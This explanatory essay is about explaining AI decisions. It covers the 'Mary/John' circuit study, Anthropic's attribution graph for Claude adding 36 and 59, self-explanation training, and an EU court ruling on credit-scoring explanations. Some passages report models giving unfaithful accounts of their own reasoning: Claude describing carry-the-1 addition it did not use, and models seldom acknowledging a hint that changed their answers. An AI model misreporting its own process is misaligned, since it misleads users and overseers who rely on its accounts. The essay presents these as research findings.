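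The noise seems to disrupt the mechanism it is meant to reveal. On ordinary sentences, the name-mover heads give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they give 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' activations brought back the whole logit difference after a swap of names (a share of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces activations unlike any the network encountered in training, and they recommend swapping words where possible. Noise is also less suited to contrastive explanation, because a noisy prompt has no right answer of its own and so doesn't supply a foil.

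The results also depend on which word the researcher changes. Changing the second "John" missed most of the name-mover heads, but when Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names instead, almost every version of the technique found all three. They attribute the difference to the information that each change traces through the network. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both which name is the right answer and its position, while putting random names in the first two places changes the names but not their positions.

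A head can also go undetected because of the metric. After the names are swapped, the original right answer has an average probability of only 0.03, so no head can lower it by more than that. The negative name-mover head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11) lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. The logit difference has no such floor, and the head was detected when that metric was used.

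Not all of these disagreements count against the circuit. The failures under noise look like faults of the tool, and we have good reason to prefer the other method. But when two natural alterations highlight different heads, both results may be correct, because they are answers to different questions. Other researchers have since tested the effect of such choices on a much larger scale, which matters to anyone who wants to submit a circuit to a regulator.

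### Where the circuit ends

Most heads have some effect on the logit difference, so a researcher has to decide how large an effect must be for a head to count as part of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda set the threshold at two standard deviations, and Wang and colleagues decided to include eight backup heads. This is selection too, but by size of effect instead of abnormality or blame.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues switched off all the heads outside it. The remaining 26 heads produced a logit difference 0.46 smaller than the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. The group calls this measure faithfulness, but it is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense because it measures only whether the circuit separates the two names about as well as the model does.

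A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads did at least as well on this test and came within 0.1 of the full model. The group still preferred the larger circuit because of a further test, called completeness, in which it switched off the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. Only the larger circuit passed when the group chose the heads at random or removed a whole class. But when the group searched for the sets of heads that produced the largest gaps between circuit and model, it found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference itself. The larger circuit did no better than the smaller one under this search.

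The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which the group let run normally in all its main experiments. The model could still do the task without any single MLP except the one in the first layer, but it failed when the group removed all the later ones together. The MLPs resemble the oxygen in the Challenger example because the behaviour depends on them but the researchers chose to investigate something else. The comparison holds only if the MLPs do the same thing whichever name is right, which the group had not checked.

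For many purposes, a single cause would be enough. "Because 'John' occurs twice and 'Mary' only once" is short, contrastive and easy to test. The group tested it by inserting a remark that Mary had had a good day, so that both names occurred twice before the final "to". The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4 per cent of cases. When the inserted remark was about John, the figure was only 0.4 per cent. The group concedes that someone could have come up with these sentences without knowing the circuit. A user who only wants to predict the model's errors could therefore learn most of what they need by experimenting with sentences.

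### Complete for one question

Scientists leave out most of what they know when they explain a phenomenon. Critics of the mechanistic account of explanation in philosophy have accused its defenders of believing that more detail is always better. They argue that, on this account, every further fact about a mechanism should improve the explanation.

The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan answered this charge in 2020. On their view, a mechanistic explanation explains why something happens in one way rather than another, and a detail about the mechanism is relevant only if it makes a difference to that contrast. A complete explanation includes all the relevant details and nothing else, so adding details improves an explanation as long as they are relevant.

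The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver also considers it legitimate to shorten an explanation for practical reasons, since an ideally complete one would often be very unwieldy. If the association omits heads that make no difference between "refuse" and "approve", the refused applicant's explanation is no less complete. Shortening it because she couldn't follow the full account may be sensible, but if the omitted heads do make a difference, it leaves out something relevant to her question.

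Craver and Kaplan's view fits the "Mary" circuit well in one respect. The imaginary head that raises every name would be part of how the model arrives at "Mary", yet the explanation is no worse without it. By their standard, the explanation does have real gaps. Wang and colleagues say they don't understand what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLPs contribute. What directs the S-inhibition heads bears directly on why the model produces "Mary" rather than "John", and some of what the MLPs do probably does too, so filling in these details would improve the explanation.

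The contrast also depends on how the prompt is altered. Zhang and Nanda kept "Mary" and "John" as the measured pair but found different heads when they altered a different part of the sentence. Anyone who claims that a circuit is complete therefore has to specify both the altered prompt and the alternative answer.

The view's implications for the backup heads are less clear. Most of them have little effect while the name-mover heads are working, but a large effect once those are removed. They seem irrelevant to why the model wrote "Mary" this time, but relevant to why it would have done so even with part of the network damaged. The negative heads raise a different problem because they reduce the lead of "Mary". They don't help explain why it beat "John", but without them nobody could explain why the lead was 3.56 rather than something larger. Craver and Kaplan can reply that these are different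 contrasts, each with its own complete explanation. This reply is consistent, but it multiplies the explanations. A description meant for five audiences would have to be complete for every contrast that any of them cares about, and a circuit that is complete for one contrast may lack something needed for another.

### Fixed alterations and whole chains of reasoning

Researchers have since begun to treat these choices as part of the question. Mueller and colleagues write that "the counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent". They point out that if the altered sentence replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which differs from simply producing the right name. Their benchmark therefore supplies fixed altered versions of every example, so everyone who submits a method works on the same contrast. It covers the "Mary"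 task (40,000 sentences), arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the multiple-choice tasks, some altered versions change the order of the answers or the letters that label them.

The benchmark measures faithfulness with a formula of the same form as the one for patching:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is again a logit difference, this time between the correct answer to the original input and the correct answer to the altered one. "Empty" stands for the model with every part switched off. The benchmark evaluates each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them, and combines the results so that the comparison does not depend on an arbitrary threshold.

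It also handles the negative heads by giving two scores. One is higher when the circuit contains the parts that help the model perform the task. The other measures how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the model's, so leaving out parts that hurt performance lowers it. Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for both. But a shared benchmark can make methods comparable only on the contrasts its designers chose. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving.

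All these tasks end in a single short answer. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes comparison harder because two runs on slightly different prompts soon produce different text. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by feeding the model the same finished response after the original prompt and after an altered one. At every point in the response, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to the likely next words. They don't measure a particular pair of words, as the earlier tasks did, so the only foil is the one in the prompt.

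They then train a small network to edit the activations at one layer so that the model, given one prompt, produces the probabilities it would have produced given the other. They measure success as 1 − L/D, where D is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities before editing and L is the distance that remains afterwards. For one of their two models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the editing recovered 47.8 per cent of the difference, leaving more than half unexplained.

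They tested the models on difficult moral situations that people had described, and altered the prompt to suggest that the person describing the situation was in the wrong. This suggestion reduced the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent, but they found an explicit acknowledgement of it in only 113 of 500 responses. The accuracy of the other model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, fell less, from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent, and they found at least 4 acknowledgements in 500 responses.

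Much of the influence passed through the words of the question and through tokens with almost no content, such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. The researchers tested this hypothesis by patching the original models at those positions. In one Gemma example, patching in activations from the run without the suggestion made the model more likely to describe the author as feeling "guilt" rather than being "suspicious". Someone who read only the finished response would have had no reason to ask about that word.

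## How a language model adds 36 and 59, and what it tells the user

Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, and a user would have no obvious reason to doubt the explanation. But when the researchers traced the computation behind the 95, they found that the model had done the sum differently (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

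In the "Mary" and "John" example, researchers were explaining a network to other researchers. Here an end user has asked the question, and the mechanistic description competes with the model's own answer.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Wang and colleagues described attention heads and let the MLPs run normally. The Anthropic group did nearly the reverse. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), starts by training a second network to imitate the MLPs. This network uses features instead of the original neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

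The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the group adds "error nodes", which make up the difference between the imitation and the original but have no interpretation. The group also copies the attention weights from the original run. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

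An attribution graph is a diagram of this replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An arrow shows how much one node adds to another, which is the first node's activation multiplied by a weight. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It rates each node by its influence on the output along all possible paths:

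B = A + A² + A³ + …

The matrix A contains the share of each node's input that comes from each other node, ignoring plus and minus signs. A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. Suppose one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies a fifth of the output's input. The path through both counts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The program removes nodes and arrows with little influence. At the default setting, this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the share of behaviour explained falls by 20 per cent.

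Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different settings on a prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining features account for:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Even the smallest of these graphs would be too much for most users to take in. The researchers therefore group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram with a few labelled boxes. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. A program first selects what to keep by size of influence, and people then choose from that what they find interesting.

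### Two paths to 95

In the diagram for 36 + 59, one path works out roughly how large the sum is. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds into one for sums ending in 5. The two paths run in parallel and combine at the end, and a sum that is near 92 and ends in 5 is 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path of medium precision between these two.)

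The model has memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, much as people memorise the addition table for single digits. The schoolbook method then carries the 1 from 15 to the tens, but the diagram has no such step. The rough path estimates the size of the sum from the size of the two numbers.

Because the diagram describes the replacement model, the group tested it on Haiku itself by reversing the activity of some features. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The separation of the paths is better supported, since suppressing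 the rough features also did not affect the last-digit path.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. Going by the journal's numbering, the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998, so the last-digit path is probably not an accident of one prompt.

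Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced 95 in the conversation, to check whether it adds differently there than when it completes "36+59=". They found the same features.

### About a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the figure is hard to quantify precisely, and "satisfying" is their own judgement. They stress that the published cases are the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, a trained person usually needs one or two hours to see the overall picture, so a company could hardly offer such an analysis to everyone who asks a chatbot how it did something.

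One common reason for failure is that the graphs take the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature for text following "(b)" was active. This is true but, much like Willie Sutton's answer to the priest, it misses the question. It doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that happens in the choice of where to attend.

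The replacement model can also differ from the real one. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over later layers. People can also mislabel features. The researchers first thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, then found that it represented "6 plus 9" when they plotted its activity on a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They could correct the label because addition is so orderly, but there is no such grid for the features involved in refusing a housing application.

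### What the user may want to know

"How did you get that?" can be a question about the process that produced the 95. The attribution graph shows that process, at least in outline, and the model's reply misdescribes it. Someone who used the reply to predict the model's mistakes would expect errors like 85, which is off by ten and is what a person gets by forgetting to carry the 1. When the researchers disrupted the last-digit path, the model gave 98 or 91, which are off by only three or four.

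Most people who ask a calculator or a colleague this question probably want to check the answer. The model's reply is the better explanation for this purpose because every step in it is correct and the user can repeat the steps on paper. If the result had been wrong, the user could have found the error this way. The graph doesn't help a reader check whether 95 is right, because it describes the mechanism that produced the answer, and a mechanism can also produce a wrong answer.

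The user may also want to know why the answer is 95 rather than 85, the number they had worked out themselves. They probably forgot to carry the 1, so the model's reply gives them the explanation they need, which is about arithmetic.

The rough path must explain why the *model* wrote 95 rather than 85. Both numbers end in 5, so the last-digit path favours them equally, but 95 is much closer to 92. If the foil is 96, the last-digit path becomes the obvious explanation, because both numbers are near 92 but only one ends in 5. As with the spider and the beetle, the part worth mentioning depends on the alternative.

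The graph traces what contributed to the score for 95, not to its lead over another number, so it can include features that raise the score of every number. Lindsey and colleagues found many such features in their addition graphs, including some that only indicate that the prompt is about mathematics. They call these features "boring" and leave them out of their diagrams, although the model needs them. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is why the model wrote 95 rather than another number.

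### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces the person who receives it. The carry-the-one reply is plausible but unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the schoolbook method, and it learned to do sums because training rewarded right answers regardless of how the model computed them. The mismatch could therefore arise without any intention to deceive.

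In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that an explanation needs more than faithfulness. They studied text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful explanations because the predictor provably saw nothing else.

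The selector may already have made the decision. Suppose a film review mentions the history of Iran and says the writer was "disappointed" that the film was so short. The selector might base its verdict on "Iran" but highlight "disappointed" only because that leads the predictor to the same verdict. The reader would then see a sensible reason that played no part in the selector's decision. The selector could even encode its verdict in the positions of the highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a system's verdicts from these positions alone. For one system and a set of film reviews, it was right 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. They note that this does not prove the predictor used such a code, only that nothing ruled it out.

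Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people read an explanation of a model as they read an explanation of someone's behaviour. If we hear that a woman drank water because she was thirsty, we learn a cause and also attribute a desire to her. Similarly, when a translation system keeps giving "doctor" a masculine form, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs. Highlighted words likewise suggest to users that the system summarised the text before deciding, or that it is justifying a decision it has already made. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require "aligned faithfulness", which means that the causal account must be true and the model must also behave as people will expect from reading it.

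The reply about carrying the 1 fails on both counts. If a person said "I carried the 1", that would be good evidence that they could add much longer numbers in the same way, because the method works for any length. A user may well expect the same of the model, but the model's reply is not evidence that it can do this.

The argument also applies to the researchers' diagrams, whose labels can mislead a reader even when the graph is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss networks built from named modules. Other researchers had called these networks unfaithful because some modules did not do what their names suggested, even though the diagram of modules described the computation precisely. A box labelled "the sum is near 92" could mislead in the same way. A reader may imagine someone making an estimate and then correcting it, when the label only summarises which sums activate a group of features.

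### Training a model to explain itself

If models learn to explain by imitating people, perhaps they could learn from facts about their own workings instead. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing interpretability methods to collect tens of thousands of such facts, then trained models to state them in words. In the first task, the model received a feature and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. In the second, it had to predict whether and how patching an activation would change the output. In the third, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what.

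They also tested whether a model has privileged access to its own workings, which would let it learn to explain itself better than another model can. The table gives scores out of 100. For features, another language model judged how close each description was to a reference description. For the other two tasks, the score is the percentage of predictions that were completely correct.

| Task | Model being explained | Trained on itself | Different model, trained | Itself, untrained |
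|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Predict the effect of patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| Predict the effect of a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

The results from the untrained models support the suspicion that a model's ordinary explanations are a poor guide to its workings. The researchers chose questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time, but the untrained Qwen model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases. Training made a large difference, and each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger related model, scored at most 74.1 on describing the smaller model's features.

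It is less clear that the advantage comes from being the same model. Two closely related models of the same size, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 77.0 and 77.1 on those features, no worse than the model itself. Li and colleagues think the advantage comes from having similar activations, and the larger model did improve when they first trained a translation between its activations and the smaller model's. "Privileged access" may therefore be a matter of degree, and closely related models may share it.

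The term "self-explanation" also applies only loosely. The researchers trained a copy of the model to explain the unchanged original, so the copy no longer works in quite the same way as the model it describes. Its training data came from other interpretability methods, and it may have learned their errors too. In each task the researchers specified the feature, the patch or the hint in advance, and the copy never had to explain a whole computation, such as how a model got from 36 and 59 to 95.

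The hint task is the closest to a question that a member of the public might ask. "Without the hint, the answer would have been C" has the same form as "the word would have been 'approve' if your letter had mentioned your income". But success with one-letter hints doesn't show that a model could make such statements reliably about a housing application. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods. They also warn that more accurate explanations could lead users to trust a model too much.

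### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026, another group took a different approach and looked for the parts of a model's internal state that it could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their instrument the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ they compute

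J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is an activation at that layer and h_final is an activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts, which separates a general readiness to say a word from its use in one particular text. Multiplying a new activation by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say.

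The words need not appear in the prompt or the answer. When the group asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists included "halfway" and "done" as it counted. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still spoke fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the corresponding representations. So at least some of what a model is ready to say about its reasoning is also used in that reasoning.

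According to Anthropic's summary, these representations play no part in most of what a language model does, including grammar and the recall of simple facts. If adding two small numbers is similarly automatic, the model may be unable to report the features for "near 92" and "ends in 5", and it would have had little but the schoolbook method to offer when asked. This is a conjecture, but it would fit both results.

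Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly uninterpretable. The main limitation for the user's question is that a model can be ready to say a word that doesn't describe what it is doing. The lens also lists words without the relations between them. If "carry" appeared near the top of a list while the model added 36 and 59, a researcher would still have to find out whether the model was carrying a digit or only preparing to say that it had.

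## Why a phone contract was refused: what a court said an affected person is owed

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency had reached this result. The dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) what someone in her position can demand.

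Unlike a user who asks a chatbot how it added two numbers, CK could not repeat the question or check the answer on paper. But she had a legal right under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when no human takes part in the decision and it affects them significantly.

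The agency had told CK her score and said that it had "given equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to say more. The agency objected that the rest was a trade secret, but in October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. CK still received nothing more, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. She challenged the city's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to determine what the agency must disclose.

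### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

1. the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula
3. the value that the agency had given her for each factor
4. the intervals within which different data receive the same value (as when everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same points for age)

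With these four items CK could have recalculated her score. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the agency calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the agency really used this formula.

There was good reason to check the information CK had received. According to the Vienna court, it showed her to have very good credit standing, while the actual profile treated her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month. "Equal weighting" may have described some calculation, but apparently not the one behind the refusal. Claude's account of carrying the 1 similarly described a calculation other than the one it had used, although the user did get the right sum.

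The Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice in 2022, but they had to wait until the Court decided a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In that case, the Court held in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. An agency may therefore owe an explanation for a refusal that another company issued.

### Why the formula is not enough

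The Court began with the word "meaningful". The Dutch version of the GDPR requires useful information and the Romanian version relevant information, while the Spanish and Polish versions stress the importance of the information. The English and German words can mean either that the information is understandable or that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another.

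The Court then reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their GDPR rights to express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The agency must explain, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied.

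Sending her only a complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The agency may include the formula, but it must also give her an explanation that meets the standard, and it can't refuse on the grounds that its calculations are too complex to explain.

The judgment does not say what kind of model the agency used, but the expert's list suggests a formula with a limited number of factors rather than a neural network. This makes the ruling more relevant to mechanistic interpretability, because a formula with all its values and intervals is a complete account of the calculation, while the 26 attention heads that produce "Mary" are a partial account with acknowledged gaps. If an exact and complete account of a simple calculation is not a sufficient explanation for CK, a circuit is very unlikely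 to be sufficient for the housing applicant.

However, the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is only plausible. The Court requires the explanation to be both faithful and intelligible, even if the company finds this difficult.

### Three ways to reach four points

The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one about the income missing from the housing applicant's letter. The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so it left the decision about CK to the Vienna court.

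Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves everyone who scores at least 4:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + max(0, years at address − 2)

Income is in thousands of euros a month, and the last term means that only the years after the second count. An applicant earns 3,000 euros, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for one year. Her score is 6 − 3 + 0 = 3, so the lender refuses her. Each of three single changes would have been enough:

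| Change | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 euros more income | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| No missed payment | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Two more years at her address | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

One more year at her address would not have helped, because the first two years don't count. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) warn about this kind of effect in *Explaining Explanations in AI* when they discuss a common alternative, which gives each factor a single weight for its influence near the applicant's own data. Here income would get a weight of 2, missed payments −3 and years at the address 0. She would conclude that her address was irrelevant, although the lender would approve her after two more years there.

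They illustrate the point with Miller's arthropods. Someone who thinks an animal with six legs and four wings is a bee won't change their mind on hearing that it has only three wings, since it has probably lost one. If it has only two, they may well decide that it is a fly.

Suppose the lender approved two of the applicant's neighbours. Eva earns 4,000 euros and is otherwise in the same position as the applicant, so she scores 5. Paul earns 3,000 euros and has also lived there for a year, but he has never missed a payment, so he scores 6. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her but approved Eva, the answer is her income. The missed payment can't explain the difference, because Eva missed one too. If she asks about Paul, the answer is the missed payment, and her income is irrelevant. Both answers are true of her score. Lipton made the same kind of comparison with Smith and Jones.

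Neither neighbour shows her how close she came to getting the contract. She might think from the comparison with Eva that she needs another 1,000 euros a month, when 500 would be enough.

### The case for counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had argued for counterfactual explanations in an earlier paper, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result. A statement such as "we would have approved you if your income had been 500 euros higher" can do all of this without requiring the reader to understand the model or the company to reveal it.

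They proposed to find such statements by searching for the application x′ that gets the desired result while staying as close as possible to the real application x. One way to measure the distance is

d(x, x′) = sum of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / sᵢ

where i runs over the factors and sᵢ is the typical spread of factor i among applicants. Dividing by the spread makes it possible to compare euros with years.

The method has since become familiar in finance. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, list counterfactual explanations among the methods institutions use to explain complex models, and link them directly to the GDPR's requirement of meaningful information. They interviewed twenty finance professionals, who treated accuracy and compliance as non-negotiable and speed and cost as secondary. If these professionals are typical, applicants will get roughly the explanations the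 law requires.

With a language model, it is hard to know which changes to try. The lender's formula has only three factors, but there are countless ways to change a 500-word letter. A mechanistic description could help. If researchers found features in the housing association's model that represent the applicant's postcode and influence whether it writes "refuse", the association would know to test different postcodes. The applicant would then receive the test result and would not need to see the features.

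### Which changes, and who chooses them

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan think these explanations are much more subjective than they look. Their first objection, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), is that a change in a number is not itself an action a person can take. To raise their income by 500 euros, a person has to work longer hours or find a new job, and either may affect other factors.

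The lender's formula shows how an explanation can be true of one application and still be bad advice for the next. Another applicant earns 3,000 euros, has missed three payments and has lived at his address for eight years, so he scores 6 − 9 + 6 = 3. The lender tells him that another 500 euros would have been enough. He moves to a different town for a job that pays 1,000 euros more and applies again. He has lost the 6 points for his time at the old address, so his score is now 8 − 9 + 0 = −1.

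They also object to measuring distance by the distribution of the data. For the applicant with one missed payment, the smallest change in plain units is the one in income, at 0.5. But suppose the typical spread is 0.8 for income, 1 for missed payments and 4 for years at an address. Dividing each change by its spread gives distances of 0.625 for income, 1 for the missed payment and 0.5 for the address, so the "closest" change is to stay at her address for two more years. Waiting isn't easier for her just because other applicants differ widely in how long they have lived somewhere. And by then the lender may have changed its formula, another possibility that such explanations tend to ignore.

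Someone therefore has to decide which changes are feasible, and in practice the company does. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this. Counterfactual explanations are supposed to respect people's freedom to decide for themselves, but to find out what is feasible for an applicant, the company would have to learn more about her life and make judgments on her behalf. Choosing the changes also gives the company considerable power. A lender could mention whichever change suits its business, and the applicant could not tell what it had left out. It could list more changes, but each one would reveal more of a model that it may want to keep secret.

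These objections are serious when counterfactuals are used as advice, but less serious when they are used to contest a decision, because the change then doesn't have to be feasible. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, but she can dispute it if the bank recorded it by mistake. Sex was among the data on the expert's list. Being told "we would have approved you if you were a man" wouldn't help her get approved next time, but it would give her strong grounds for a complaint. A company that mentioned only feasible changes would leave that explanation out.

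The Court said the right exists mainly so that people can contest the decision. It suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, but didn't require that the person be able to change that data. If there were only three factors, a lender could list all three changes. With hundreds, someone has to choose which to include, and the Court didn't say how.

### Two profiles of the same person

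A counterfactual explanation would not have shown why one of CK's results made her look very creditworthy and another made her look unable to pay 10 euros a month. If both calculations used the same data, no change to the data explains why the results differ.

The Court said that if the agency had merely failed to send CK the actual profile, she could demand it under her general right to see her personal data, which includes data the agency itself generated. But if the Vienna court confirmed that the two results differed, the agency would also have to explain the difference as part of the logic involved.

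The judgment does not say what caused the discrepancy, but the lender's formula can show what an explanation might look like. Suppose the lender had told the applicant that it weighted all three factors equally, and had sent her a score that it calculated as

2 × income − 2 × missed payments + 2 × years at address = 6 − 2 + 2 = 6

That is well above 4, while her actual score was 3. One point of the difference comes from the missed payment, for which the actual formula subtracts 3 points instead of 2. The other two come from her year at the address, which added 2 points in the version she received and nothing in the actual one. The lender could tell her this in a sentence: "The calculation we used counts a missed payment more heavily and gives no points for your first two years at an address."

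This explanation is short and contrastive, but it is about the calculation and not about her. It is also where an affected person in this case most clearly needs some information about a system's insides. Anyone can find the difference between two formulas by subtraction. If two versions of a neural network had produced the two results, researchers would have to look for the difference among features and attention heads, and might not find it.

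Mistakes like the agency's could also become more common. Evite and colleagues report that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn technical outputs into prose for staff who deal with customers, and warn that the prose may be plausible without being faithful to the underlying model. CK noticed that something was wrong only because a very good score had come with a refusal. An applicant who received a bad score and a sensible but false explanation of it would have no such mismatch to notice.

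### What goes to the authority or the court

CK couldn't easily have checked a better explanation either. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to verify that the explanation is accurate. The Court of Justice answered that she can check her own data under the general right of access, but it did not make the expert's list a minimum for every applicant.

The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much of the information the applicant receives, which may be all of it. An Austrian law generally denied people access where it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests must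 be weighed case by case.

An expert working for the court could use the formula to recalculate CK's score and compare the result with what the agency had told her. CK could then rely on a short explanation because somebody had checked it against the full one. But the Court requires this disclosure only where the company claims that the information is protected, so in other cases an applicant may have to take the short explanation on trust.

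According to the judgment, the explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it isn't binding.

### When a human signs the refusal

The right that CK relied on may not cover a refusal that an employee has considered and approved. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is broader in this respect because it includes decisions with a human in the loop, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing loan applications, according to Euronews (2025).

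The person can ask what role the AI system played in the decision-making procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. Neither a circuit nor a counterfactual can show the system's role, because that depends on facts outside the network: whether the employee read the application, how often employees overrule the score, and what happens to them if they do.

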